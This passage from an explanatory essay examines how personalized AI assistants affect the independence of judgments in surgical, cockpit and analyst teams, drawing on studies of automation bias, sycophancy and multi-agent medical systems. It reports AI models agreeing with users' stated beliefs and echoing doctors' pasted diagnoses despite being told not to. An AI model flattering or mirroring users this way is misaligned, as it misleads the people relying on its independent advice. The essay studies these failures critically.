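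Replacing one of three people with an AI reduces the number of human pairs who can talk to each other from three to one. Adding an AI to a full surgical team would not remove any pairs, but people may still choose to talk to the AI instead of each other. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people in discussions with both human and AI members often addressed criticisms and requests for clarification to the AI members, because they worried that a follow-up question to a person might sound confrontational. They found the AI easier to question, but considered the humans' answers more valuable. An anesthetist might similarly question an AI's summary of the plan instead of questioning the surgeon, who is the person able to change the plan.

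Whether AI participants displace human conversation seems to depend on their design. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared online discussions with and without AI participants. People replied to each other 0.48 times per participant without AI, 0.35 times with generic AI participants, and 0.50 times with AI participants that had distinct personas. With either kind of AI, people's posts went unanswered much less often. However, an online thread has more room for extra voices than a two-minute briefing.

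### Authentic or assigned?

When everyone knows an AI will object on schedule, its dissent is assigned, so the objection itself is no more evidence of a problem than a human devil's advocate's would be. A human advocate may at least believe the argument and will have to live with the decision. The AI's advantage is that nobody has to take on an unpopular role, which probably explains why juniors liked having it in the discussion even though it rarely changed the outcome.

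An AI that objected only when it found a problem would be closer to an authentic dissenter in one respect, because its silence would also be evidence that a plan was sound. Suppose the AI objects to 40 of the 50 seriously flawed plans in the hypothetical hospital. For at least half of its objections to be correct, it could object to no more than 40 of the 950 sound plans, or about 4%. If it objected to 10% of the sound plans, only about 30% of its objections would be correct, and surgeons might learn to ignore it. None of these experiments tested whether a professional team would give more weight to an AI that objected rarely and was usually right.

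The relay had the opposite effect. A person had a reason to object, but the relay presented the objection as another routine challenge from a machine. The juniors' main problem in this experiment was getting seniors to take them seriously, and the relay removed the seniors' best reason to listen. Yan's hidden contrarians had the standing of a human dissenter only because participants were deceived about what they were.

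An AI's standing matters less when its objection points to something people can check. A surgeon can dismiss a general warning about the risks of keyhole surgery in elderly patients more easily than a message that the notes contain no recent ultrasound scan of this patient's heart. An AI with access to the notes could raise the missing scan at the briefing, but it could not raise the fainting, which the nurse has mentioned only to a private assistant.

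## How can a team use assistants and keep its members' judgments independent?

Only the nurse can tell the surgical team that the patient fainted, so its members need to bring their own facts and opinions to the briefing, even if they have all used assistants. Several measures could help, but most of the evidence for them comes from professionals working alone or from tests of AI models, so their effect on a whole team is partly inferred.

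### Judging before asking

If members write down their judgments before consulting an assistant, the team has a record of what each of them thought without it. The assistant may still change a member's mind, but the team can then see the change.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw an image-reading AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the AI's results and could revise.

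| | Saw AI from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. Judging first made radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Those who saw the AI from the start also agreed with each other somewhat more, which suggests that their opinions were less independent. With only 19 participants, several of these differences could be due to chance.

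Committing to an answer also seems to have made people stubborn. The radiologists who judged first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, and they were less inclined to ask a colleague about a conflict. A surgeon who has written "safe to proceed" might likewise dismiss both the assistant and the anesthetist. People might be more willing to reconsider if they wrote down a probability and what would change it.

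People revise their judgments more when the AI's answers are better than theirs by a wider margin. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormone disorders and then saw an AI's answers. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists.

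An individual doctor may even do better by using the AI before making a judgment. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed for joint diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they judged the case before using it, and 85% if they used it first. The three-point gap could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

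Part of the reason may be that the doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the chat. The AI was instructed to disregard these answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. To avoid this, members should write their judgments where the assistant cannot read them, although Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

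The written record is useful even if the member later follows bad advice, because the team can still go back to the first judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments in which people who gave verdicts before seeing wrong AI advice were more accurate than people who gave them after seeing it.

Making a judgment before consulting the AI appears to add only a little time. Fogliato's radiologists spent just over three minutes per image in either order. Everett's doctors took about a minute longer per case when they judged first, though that difference could be due to chance. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung scans and estimated that consulting AI after one's own reading adds 78 seconds, but the true effect could range from saving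 about one minute to adding three and a half.

### Asking a neutral question

Users can reveal their opinion in how they phrase a request. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much this affects sycophancy. The researchers had an AI rewrite 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. It turned each question into a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, some in the first person and some about "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the versions, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

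Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, markedly lower than replies to the other versions. Scores rose with the user's certainty and were higher with "I believe" than with "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy by having the model turn a statement into a question before replying. This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model received only the question. As with the doctors' pasted diagnoses, withholding the opinion from the model worked better than instructing the model to resist it.

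The typical sycophancy score was only 1 out of 15, and scores were lower for medical topics than for hobbies or relationships. The messages were artificial, with no user profile and no conversation beyond the first reply, and the topics had no right answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether neutral questions would lead doctors to better decisions.

A request phrased as a question can still assume a decision. For example, "How do I do this keyhole operation safely?" assumes that the surgeon will operate. A more neutral question is "What should we find out before deciding whether, when and how to operate?" But the assistant can't criticize the surgeon's reasoning if it hasn't received it. The surgeon could solve this by asking the neutral question first, then describing the plan and asking for its weaknesses.

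Neutral wording also doesn't reduce the assistant's own bias, and asking for options instead of a recommendation may not either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that when doctors received a list of poor treatment plans as AI "options to consider", 17.8% of their choices were plans from the list, compared with 1.8% for doctors without AI.

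### Limiting the user profile

When a member checks a colleague's plan, the assistant could keep the member's role and expertise in the user profile but leave out opinions and past conclusions. The surgeon's profile would still include their experience in bowel surgery and preference for short, technical answers, but no longer include their views on keyhole surgery or cancellations.

Matching profiles increase inappropriate agreement, so removing the most relevant opinions from a profile should reduce it. This is an inference, because the experiments used whole profiles and did not test removing only those opinions. A model may still infer an opinion from a person's role, for example that a surgeon wants to operate.

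A simple version is to open a new chat with stored memories switched off. Everett and colleagues had their doctors start a new conversation for each case so that earlier conversations could not influence the answer. People will sometimes forget, so a hospital might prefer a separate "check a plan" mode that leaves out the opinions automatically.

The main drawback is that the assistant also loses opinions worth protecting, such as the anesthetist's caution about patients like this one. Writing down any doubt first therefore matters more.

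### Giving members different models

If members' assistants run on different models, a mistake by one model may reach only one member. How much this helps depends on how often the models go wrong together. In the earlier calculation, team members were right 80% of the time on their own and adopted their assistants' answers half the time. Suppose the assistants are right 90% of the time:

| Assistants | Majority is right | All three are wrong together |
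|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| Same answer every time | 91.0% | 2.3% |
| Same answer in half of cases, independent in the rest | 92.5% | 1.3% |
| Fully independent | 93.9% | 0.3% |

Using different models improves the majority vote even if the models are only partly independent. But for the whole team to be wrong less often than it was without assistants, the models would have to be independent in more than about three-quarters of cases. Spiro found that leading models' forecasting errors are highly correlated, which suggests that this much independence would be hard to achieve. Models from different companies are also likely to make the same mistake if they all receive the same incomplete notes.

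It seems better to give each member one model than to give everyone several. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied nine teams of experienced quiz players, who agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two different AI systems. When a team was wrong and one system supported its answer, the team rejected the other system's correct advice 64.5% of the time. A surgeon with two assistants could similarly follow the one whose advice supports the plan. If the anesthetist has the other assistant, the team will hear about the conflict at the briefing, as long as the anesthetist mentions it.

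The team then has to settle the conflict, and the assistants' stated confidence is a poor guide. When players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to decide who was right worked little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. So a surgical team should compare the evidence each assistant cited from the notes.

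Buying and testing several products costs money, and the errors a weak model adds may outweigh the benefit of its independence. Analysts are more likely than surgeons to have time to compare the products' answers.

### Saying what came from an assistant

If members say which points came from an assistant, the team can count a point once when several members got it from the same model, as intelligence agencies should have done with Curveball's reports. Few experts in the farming trial mentioned the agent without being asked, so the team will probably have to ask.

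Knowing the source may also make colleagues check more carefully. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. For a random half of the cases, the radiologists were told which of the two had marked them. They corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

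Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the AI's were more likely to lead to a correct final decision, mainly because the radiologists rejected its false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI markings. Seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment ignored objections simply because an AI had posted them, and a surgeon could do the same. To reduce that risk, the anesthetist could add evidence to the disclosure: "My assistant pointed out that there's no recent heart scan. I checked the notes, and there isn't."

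Disclosure is especially important if the assistant's answer summarizes the opinions of several AI agents. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined systems in which agents play different medical specialists, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. They used another AI to look for ten kinds of failure in 14,400 cases across six system designs.

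| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their first views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent's role carried weight that its evidence did not justify | 28.8% |
| Agents relied on facts or image details that the case did not support | 16.6% |
| The final answer ignored contradictions in the reasoning | 5.5% |
| A wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view | 5.1% |

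In one case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and the discussion then built on that mistake. In others, the system announced a consensus because several agents had picked the same option, although their reasons were incompatible. Deference to an agent's role rose from 35% of checks the first time the systems combined the opinions to 69% the third time.

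The 98.4% figure includes every case in which repetition occurred even once, so it sounds worse than it is. The AI auditor was also slightly too strict. Medical experts checked 400 of its verdicts and found 48 false alarms and only six missed failures. The 5.1% may be the most important figure, because in those cases an agent had the right answer and the system did not keep it.

No people took part in these discussions, so the rates don't apply to human teams. But a surgical team that agrees could also check whether anyone has gone back to the notes and whether its members agree for compatible reasons. If the surgeon wants to proceed because the patient's heart is healthy, and the nurse wants to proceed because the surgeon seems sure, they have only one medical reason to proceed.

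### Planting errors in drills

In a drill, trainers can put a known error into a simulated case and count how often the team notices it, voices it and acts on it. Running some cases with assistants and some without would show what the assistants change. A hospital might get results like these invented ones:

| | Without assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a planted error | 50 | 50 |
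| Someone noticed it | 40 | 42 |
| Someone voiced it | 32 | 25 |
| The team acted on it | 26 | 20 |

Here the assistants helped people notice slightly more errors, and teams acted on about four-fifths of the objections with or without them. The loss came from people who noticed an error but kept quiet, so the hospital should work on getting people to speak up before it looks for a more accurate assistant. With so few cases, though, the difference between 26 and 20 could easily be chance.

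Noticing is the hardest step to measure, because members may have doubts they don't voice. Trainers could ask members to write down their concerns right after each case, before anyone reveals the error. They should also include cases without errors, to count unnecessary objections.

Planting errors in an assistant's suggestions can reveal how much people rely on them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists, working individually, read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

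In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seemed to protect readers more fully. When an AI wrongly marked a brain scan as showing an aneurysm, inexperienced readers considered the scan unremarkable only 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers considered it unremarkable 63% of the time with or without the AI. Since the two studies differ on how well experts resist wrong AI advice, a hospital should include its senior surgeons in the drills as well as its trainees.

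Drills take staff away from patients and require trainers and a realistic setting. People who expect a planted error may also be more alert than usual, so drills probably overestimate how many errors a team would catch on an ordinary day.

### The surgical case under these rules

The evening before the operation, each team member spends two minutes filling in a form before opening an assistant. The form asks for their view of the plan, their estimate of the risk to the patient's heart, and anything they know about him that others may not. The surgeon writes "go ahead" and puts the risk at 5%. The anesthetist writes "postpone for a scan" and puts it at 35%. The nurse writes "go ahead", leaves the risk blank, and adds that the patient fainted at home last week.

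The last question on the form matters most for this patient, because without it the nurse might have recorded an independent opinion and still not mentioned the fainting. Members send their forms to each other that evening, while the operation is still fairly easy to postpone.

All three then ask their assistants what the team should find out before deciding whether, when and how to operate. They leave out their own views, and the assistants have no access to the members' stored opinions. The nurse's question mentions the fainting, so a competent assistant should suggest checking the patient's heart. The surgeon's assistant may still emphasize the faster recovery from keyhole surgery, which may make the surgeon surer of the plan.

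At 7:30, the nurse speaks first, then the anesthetist, then the surgeon, so that nobody has to contradict a view the surgeon has already given. Each person gives their original view and says what their assistant changed. If the assistants have moved the two doctors' estimates to 7.5% and 22.5%, as in the earlier example, the team can still see that they began at 5% and 35%. The narrower gap then seems to come from the assistants rather than from new evidence about the patient.

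The anesthetist can now point to a fact as well as a general worry, and say, "He fainted last week and hasn't had a scan. We need to postpone until he's had one." These rules make the team more likely to hear the relevant facts, but the surgeon could still refuse to act on them.

### What fits a cockpit, an operating room or an analyst's desk

The measures differ in how much time they need and in how directly researchers have tested them:

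| Measure | Where it fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Planning and analysis | Experiments with professionals working alone |
| Neutral questions | Planning and analysis | Tests of AI answers, not of users' decisions |
| Limited profile | Planning and analysis | Indirect |
| Different models | Mainly analysis | Indirect, from forecasts and quiz teams |
| Disclosure | Any setting, if brief | One randomized experiment with radiologists |
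| Drills | Any setting, in advance | Planted errors shown to individual readers |

None of these experiments tested the measures, alone or together, in a whole surgical team, cockpit crew or group of analysts using personalized assistants.

In a cockpit emergency that lasts seconds, a crew has no time to write down judgments or reword questions. Time pressure may also make bad advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct earlier estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it led to larger errors. Crews should therefore prepare in the simulator, where a trainer can plant a wrong answer in an automated system and see whether either pilot challenges it.

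Some emergencies leave more time. The crew of Flight 173 circled for about an hour, so each man could have estimated how many minutes of fuel remained before hearing the captain's estimate. Analysts have days, so they can use every measure. They could also date each written judgment, so that a manager can check whether a later consensus rests on new evidence or on the same assistant's answer passed between colleagues.
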